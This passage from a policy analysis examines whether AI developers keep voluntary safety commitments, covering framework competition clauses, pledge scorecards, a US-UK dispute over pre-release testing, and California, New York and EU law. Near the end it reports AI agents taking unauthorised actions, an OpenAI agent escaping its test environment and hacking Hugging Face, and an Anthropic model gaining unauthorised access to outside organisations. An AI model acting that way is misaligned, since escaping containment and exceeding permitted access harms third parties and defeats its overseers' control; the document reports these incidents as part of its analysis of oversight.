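Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, as Anthropic now is, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion of stock, so the $2 million option makes a lawsuit possible for many more investors. They would still have to overcome the protection for informed and disinterested directors.

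Nobody else can use the statute to make directors put safety first. Under it, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A government that wants a model withdrawn therefore gains no legal right from the company's public benefit status. But the company can't use shareholders as an excuse for refusing, since its directors are free to agree.

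### Rivals who were not asked

If only one developer withdraws a model, it may lose customers to its competitors. C already includes this lost revenue, so the loss counts as a separate reason only if it causes some further harm. The harm usually cited is that the world becomes less safe when careful companies fall behind.

Losing users to rivals is unlikely to justify refusing a pause of a few days. Most people who switch to a rival for a weekend have no intention of attacking anyone, so their choice of model makes little difference to security. Attackers who switch do matter, but the estimate of Δp, the change in the probability of an attack, should already account for them. Commercial losses are a more plausible reason to refuse when pauses continue over months or years. A developer that keeps pausing alone could lose the money and staff it needs for safety research, while less careful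 rivals gain influence over how the industry develops.

A developer can comply with a request and still complain that officials have singled it out. But it can't defend a weak safeguard just by showing that other developers' safeguards are equally weak. Britain's Health and Safety Executive warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of what is reasonably practicable.

### How frameworks make room for rivals

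Anthropic and OpenAI both account for competition in their safety frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could do catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

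The February 2026 rewrite gave competition a much larger role by turning the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

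In the post that announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, and only some of them concern competition:

- Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

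Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead. It will also delay to match its competitors if all those with similarly advanced models can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay. The appendix contains no promise to delay if a serious competitor is careless, when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

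The policy makes it harder for executives to use this argument. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the safety officer can approve it themselves.

Later versions have kept this approach. An April update made it clearer that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, so Anthropic can't cite the policy as a reason to keep a model online. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, still lists the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

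Defenders of Anthropic's rewrite think the old rule had become too rigid. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the old policy had read as unconditional, and that Anthropic's employees had told him only that the company would revise it as it learned more, never that it depended on what other companies did.

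The footnote weakens the claim that the old policy was unconditional, though few readers would have taken it as the main point. Anthropic also deserves credit for announcing the change openly and, by its own account, before its models reached the levels concerned. But competitive pressure was obvious in 2023, and resisting it is a large part of a safety commitment's purpose. If a company can drop a promise when keeping it would mean falling behind rivals, governments shouldn't rely on that promise in a race.

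In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

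Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when it appeared. If OpenAI used the clause, it would be following its own rule, not breaking it, and readers of the framework would have had fair warning. The conditions are also reasonable as written. But OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and being slightly more careful than a reckless company is a low standard. The clause still appears to be in force. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but on September 1 it was still applying the framework to Astra and linking to the April 2025 post.

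The Anthropic and OpenAI provisions concern the companies' own safeguards and the pace of their work, not a government's request to fix a particular flaw. A developer could try to extend the reasoning to such a request, but it would have to show that the cost of that fix would put it at a serious disadvantage.

OpenAI's recent conduct suggests that a developer can sometimes bear that disadvantage. The company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to the ai-today.org news article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

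## Do developers do what they promised when nothing compels them?

If OpenAI's pause cost as much as the company says, it went beyond anything a government had required. But one case is little evidence of how often developers keep voluntary promises. Researchers have tried to measure that, mostly by reading what companies publish about themselves. Some developers also faced a real test in September 2026, when the American and British governments wanted opposite things from them.

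### Scoring the 2023 pledge

The most detailed measurement covers the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the pledge's eight items into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. For example, they divided the item on rewarding outsiders who report flaws into two indicators: whether the company offers bounties or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty programme covers AI systems.

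A company earned a point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%.

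Scores varied even more between promises than these averages suggest:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and uses | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
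| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is misleading because the researchers gave the points for marking to half of the companies, which made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 83.9%, which is still good. Without the four marking indicators, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

The bottom score has two values because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The introduction lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, which makes the average 17%, but the detailed table gives it full marks, which makes the average 23%. With only three indicators for this promise, one company's score can move the average by six percentage points, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

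Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 had described what their models could do, which any seller would want to do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through memoranda that let the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, test their models directly. The researchers did not count selling AI to the government or testifying in Congress toward this point.

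### What a low score means

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, which doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Apart from the item on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did. A company might guard its model weights very well and say nothing, partly because describing the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so others could probably disclose more safely.

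A high score can also overstate how well a company kept its promises. When a pledge was vague, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company had also done things that worked against the pledge's goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. It would be hard to score this pledge much more accurately, because a promise to work on "protecting children" doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

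It is also unclear from the scores whether the pledge changed anything. The first companies to sign may have scored higher because they had more time to publish documents, or because they were already doing more. The researchers favour the second explanation, since both groups had had at least 15 months. If they are right, the pledge partly described what careful companies would have done anyway. Such a pledge would still be useful to the public, but officials couldn't count on it once keeping it became inconvenient.

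The study recommends that future pledges be precise, fit the kind of company that signs them, and let the public check the results. The September 2026 White House accord partly follows this advice by calling for outside auditors, who can see records that researchers relying on blog posts can't. But a committee of each company's board is to evaluate the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A report that goes only to the board would do little to help the public check the results.

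### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul pledge contains one promise that is unusually easy to check: to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025.

That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the pledge. By November 2025 the pledge had twenty signatories, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, still had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

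*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, names six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It separately lists IBM, which had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting them as signatories without a framework gives eight. The list is undated, so some of these companies may have published one since.

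About 60% of the signatories kept a promise that only required them to publish a document by a deadline, which posed no real technical obstacle. The largest American developers did so, and most of the companies that didn't publish build less capable models. Their failure is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, though a signatory that didn't expect to build frontier models could have written a short framework saying so.

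Publishing a framework is only the first part of the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among the companies with published policies, although The Midas Project had judged that Meta fell short of the full promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the process. The criteria draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers said might be natural for such a young field. They were more troubled that vague commitments made it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute of this kind.

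The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the newest broad assessment, grades safety practices more than promises. Its expert panel gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades, while Anthropic ranked first with a C+. According to the institute's summary of the grades, no company got more than a B- for its safety framework or a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks.

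Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Any scorecard that compares conduct only with current promises would miss this, because a company that is about to break a rule can rewrite it first and keep a clean record. A fairer test would compare the company's conduct with every version of the promise, and record when each change was made and how close the company was to triggering the commitment. On such a test, the timing of Anthropic's February 2026 change would count in its favour. But the commitments that these four companies weakened were among the most demanding they had made.

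### Britain loses early access to a model

Scorecards are little help in predicting what a company will do when one government wants it to continue a practice and another wants it to stop. Britain's AISI had tested leading models before their release since soon after its founding in 2023. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a restricted model with relaxed safeguards, on September 1, 2026, AISI had not received it.

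The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. Anthropic did not explain the decision to reporters. Its launch announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to expand access, including to international partners. This suggests the choice was not entirely Anthropic's own.

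The model's danger doesn't explain the decision very well. At about the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and OpenAI had judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Excluding AISI probably made testing less thorough. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August, its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than CAISI overall. If so, a review by CAISI alone could miss problems that AISI would have found.

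On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also taken part in the Fable 5 talks. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Both companies declined to comment.

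Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on September 22. He counts it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The evidence for this is weaker than for Mythos 5.1, because Politico described what the White House had asked for and neither company confirmed what it had done.

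The White House said it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). When a model can find unknown flaws in software, it makes sense to let defenders patch them before many people can use it. But this is a better reason to delay access for foreign companies than for a small government team that has handled such models for years. A senior official gave Politico another reason, which has little to do with security: the developers are American, and reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

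### What had the companies promised AISI?

Anthropic has not publicly promised to give AISI every new model. The announcements of their joint testing set no terms for ending it, and the Seoul pledge's clearest mentions of government access concern a company's home government. A fuller agreement between a developer and AISI might include terms that these announcements don't. On the public record, Anthropic disappointed AISI but did not break a specific commitment to it.

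Anthropic may still have owed AISI a warning that it would not get Mythos 5.1. After years of early access, British officials could reasonably plan around getting the next model. On Scanlon's view of what we owe people whose expectations we raise, Anthropic then had to at least tell AISI before the launch and explain why, as far as it was allowed to. Anthropic treated AISI badly if AISI learned only from the launch announcement, but it probably did all that its earlier statements required if it told AISI weeks earlier.

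The case also creates a problem for David Sacks's argument that a company that stresses safety should grant officials' safety requests. In September, granting the American request meant less outside testing before release, at least for a while. British officials wanted more testing, also for a safety reason. A general emphasis on safety can't oblige a company to satisfy both governments, and it doesn't determine which one the company should follow. Anthropic would have needed to judge their reasons, for instance by asking whether letting AISI run its tests on Anthropic's own servers would have endangered any American system.

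If Anthropic had made a firm promise, such as giving AISI access two weeks before every major release, a conflicting US directive with legal force would have excused it from keeping that promise, because a promise doesn't exempt a company from the law. An informal request alone would not have excused it. Anthropic would also have had to ask AISI to release it from the promise, or show that the consequences of refusing the White House would have been disproportionate.

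Refusing the White House could have had serious consequences for Anthropic. The Commerce Department could still reimpose its June export controls, so a White House request carried a threat even if no official mentioned it. Britain had no comparable power over the company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make developers share models and depends on their goodwill. A loose promise to one government does little to bind a company when a government with more power over it asks for the opposite.

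A developer could at least make its promise to a foreign tester more honest by stating what would override it. For example, it could promise to provide each model before release unless its home government objects, to tell the tester immediately if that happens, and to hand over the model once the objection ends. AISI would then know how far to rely on the arrangement, and an objection from Washington would be harder to keep secret.

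### How access came back

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic publicly. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to collaborate with partners "including Anthropic", and cited its test of Astra. Officials privately worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers.

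Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex disagree about what Britain should do, but neither expects goodwill to be enough. McBride thought any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years was "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Newton-Rex argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it depends on developers to volunteer their models, and that governments should make testing mandatory.

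On October 11 The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that the change followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing models, whereas most other reports describe a request. Companies that had been through the June shutdown may have seen little difference between the two.

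Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Mythos 5.1, which was released on September 1, 40 days before the reversal, so AISI missed the chance to test it before release. The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to.

Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). That week he was due to argue in a speech that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce tighter rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. Those rules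 would not give AISI a right to test models.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The American system that AISI had to wait for is also formally voluntary. It began when OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with CAISI's predecessor. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since also agreed to let American officials review their new models before release.

The June 2 executive order, number 14409, built on this by asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to trusted partners. A developer can decline without violating the order, but Anthropic learned ten days after the signing that officials can use export controls instead.

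The 30 days matter more if foreign testers can't start until the American review ends. Suppose a developer gives officials a model on May 1 and plans to release it to partners on May 31. If the review takes the full 30 days and Britain's AISI has to wait for it, AISI gets no time with the model before that release. Either the company postpones the release at its own expense, or the British test comes too late to affect it. Testing in parallel or shortening the American review would avoid the problem.

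Outsiders can't check whether the framework requires foreign testers to wait, because the administration has not published it. Organisations from the left and the right jointly asked for its release in September, warning that secrecy would erode public trust, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The senior official who told Politico that reviewing models first was standing policy may have been describing the framework or an informal practice. Because the voluntary framework is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether a developer is following it or doing more than it requires.

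There is also evidence that officials want more than early access to new models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies and organisations could use new frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's talk of approving Fable 5 two weeks earlier, unless the official considered that case an exception.

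On October 9 the administration's new AI task force went further and said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A task force can't create a legal duty just by announcing one, but developers have a good reason to comply because they promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information about risks with governments.

### Who agreed, and how quickly

The table compares the requests for which the developer's response is reasonably clear. It leaves out the request to restrict GPT-5.6.

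| Request in 2026 | Developer's response | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| White House asks for Fable 5 to be fixed or withdrawn (June) | Anthropic argues; it shuts the model off after a directive | Under five hours from the directive; 18 days from the calls to the end of the controls |
| AISI seeks to test GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI agrees | Before public release |
| AISI seeks to test Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic does not provide it | Not before release |
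| The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seeks access to Mythos models | Anthropic provides Mythos 5 but not 5.1 | After months of talks |
| White House asks for new models to be withheld from AISI (September) | Anthropic appears to agree; OpenAI's response is unclear | By the time the request became public |

In these five cases, the speed of the developer's response seems to follow the asking government's power over it more closely than the wording of any commitment. Anthropic had published no promise to keep models from British testers, but it apparently did so promptly when the White House asked. ENISA, with no long-standing arrangement and little leverage over an American company, waited months for a model that Anthropic had already replaced with a newer version. Five cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and in most of them the company hasn't given its side.

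OpenAI's test with AISI is the best evidence that goodwill can be enough to make developers keep their promises. Astra was a powerful model with an obvious commercial launch date, and no law required OpenAI to let foreign officials examine it before release. But as far as anyone has reported, no other government had asked OpenAI to withhold it.

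## Which laws turn a published commitment into a duty?

Developers in California and the European Union now have legal duties that depend partly on what they publish, while Britain still relies on goodwill. The law requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and the authorities can penalise developers that depart from it. A developer's promise to run a certain test before release then works much like a legal rule.

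In 1982 the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a government agency checks that they are strict enough, and the state punishes violations. California adopted most of this model but left out the agency's check.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on such laws and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

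### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law requires a framework only from large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

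A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to:

- building recognised standards and industry best practice into the framework;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them;
- applying safeguards based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
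- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out;
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must address every topic, but it largely decides what to promise on each. For example, it must describe how it uses third parties, but the law doesn't set a minimum number of outside tests.

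The framework covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

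This definition probably excludes most of what worried officials about Fable 5 in June. A hacker who uses a jailbroken model to write an exploit and then runs the attack himself is overseeing the attack. The clause on expert-level help doesn't mention cyberattacks. Even if Amazon's bypass was as serious as the White House feared, SB 53 was barely relevant to it.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form, but only if they can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore argue that the information is available in a textbook or on a public website, but not that a rival's chatbot also provides it.

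SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are further barred from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly forgot to run a promised test could escape liability for saying it had run the test, but not for skipping it.

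Developers can change their frameworks without anyone's approval. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. A developer that dropped a test on Monday and released the model on Tuesday could argue that it still had four weeks to publish the change. A court might well reply that the company must comply with its published framework, which still required the test on Tuesday.

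By the time it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send that office a summary of any assessments it makes of the risks of using its models internally.

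### What California can compel

A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same limit applies to false statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is far less.

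SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention withdrawing a model or injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something). The law's whistleblower protections do provide for injunctions, so the legislature probably left them out of the penalty section deliberately. Other legal duties still apply alongside SB 53, and the attorney general may have stronger powers under general consumer law.

An official can't use SB 53 to order a developer to withdraw a model. If the developer's framework promises withdrawal in the circumstances that prompted the request, the attorney general can seek a penalty for breaking that promise, but the developer could pay it and keep the model online. If the framework contains no such promise, the official can only ask the developer to withdraw the model.

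The act also doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a company to do something that its framework forbids, the company could follow the contract without violating SB 53.

The attorney general has not publicly announced a penalty under the act. A watchdog alleged in September that OpenAI had broken its framework, which OpenAI denies (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents in 2027.

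### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban didn't depend on what a company had promised, so the state could have enforced it even against a developer that had fully followed its own framework.

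Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. She signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's language replaced much of the text, though some of New York's provisions remained. New York now uses California's definition of covered models and, like California, requires large developers to publish a framework.

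New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. When Governor Hochul announced the deal in December 2025, she mentioned penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York's main addition is a regulator. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some of the duties, and the attorney general others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department will also have broad power to make rules. The department could perhaps use that power to require more exact frameworks, but probably not to order a model's withdrawal, because the legislature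 dropped a ban that would have supported such an order.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act relies less on companies' own commitments. It puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, whether or not they have published such commitments, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

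The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to fulfil these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes its own framework, implements it and gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. The signatory also reports to the office on each new model and agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by the framework's criteria. If they aren't, its options under the Code include withdrawing the model.

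The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) mentions more than 180 organisations, but they signed a different code, on transparency about AI-generated content.

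Signing is voluntary, and mostly affects how a company proves that it obeys the act. A signatory can point to its adherence to the Code. Meta, which didn't sign, has the same statutory duties but must show in some other way that it fulfils them. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A signatory that breaks the Code hasn't automatically broken the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complied.

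The duties for new models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the model rules.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself, if necessary through access to its source code. The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act calls these demands "requests", but a provider that refuses one risks a fine, so they are closer to directives.

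The act also lets the Commission turn a company's offer directly into a duty. Before it demands a safeguard or the withdrawal of a model, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. If Anthropic had made its June 30 commitments in such a dialogue, and they addressed a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could have made them binding and fined the company for breaking them.

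### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes that the office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

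During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, says the EU AI Office considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

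The agent cases may also test the act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from testing. This is presumably unclear because the act's duties mainly concern models that a provider has put on the European market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market. SB 53 is clearer on this point because the frameworks it requires must cover internal use.

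The Commission has not announced a fine or ordered a withdrawal under these powers. Its capacity is limited, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where needed, market removal and fines. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

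### Could Washington override the states?

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, though he can have the Justice Department challenge it in court. The department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Overriding SB 53 would take a federal law or a court ruling against it.

Congress has considered several bills this year but enacted none. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators in September wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws.

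The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) explains. It would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models but keep their basic requirement that large developers publish a framework and comply with it. These developers would also need an annual independent audit and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

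Unlike the state laws, the bill would let officials take a model offline. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with cyber weapons that isn't otherwise publicly available, so it fits the Fable 5 dispute much better than SB 53's does. The bill would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on these grounds, which might have ruled out the export controls they used in June.

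### A skipped test under each law

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion promises in its framework to run a two-week test of whether each new model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. A rival announces a launch, so the developer skips the test and releases its model at once. It then states in its published report that it carried out every assessment in the framework. Two months later, an employee tells the authorities.

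California's attorney general could sue over the skipped test and over the false claim. If each counts as one violation, the penalties total at most $2 million. The good-faith exception is unlikely to protect the developer, because managers knew about the missing test. SB 53 also forbids the developer to retaliate against an employee who reports the breach, if that employee's job covers such risks. This protection matters because outsiders could hardly have discovered the breach.

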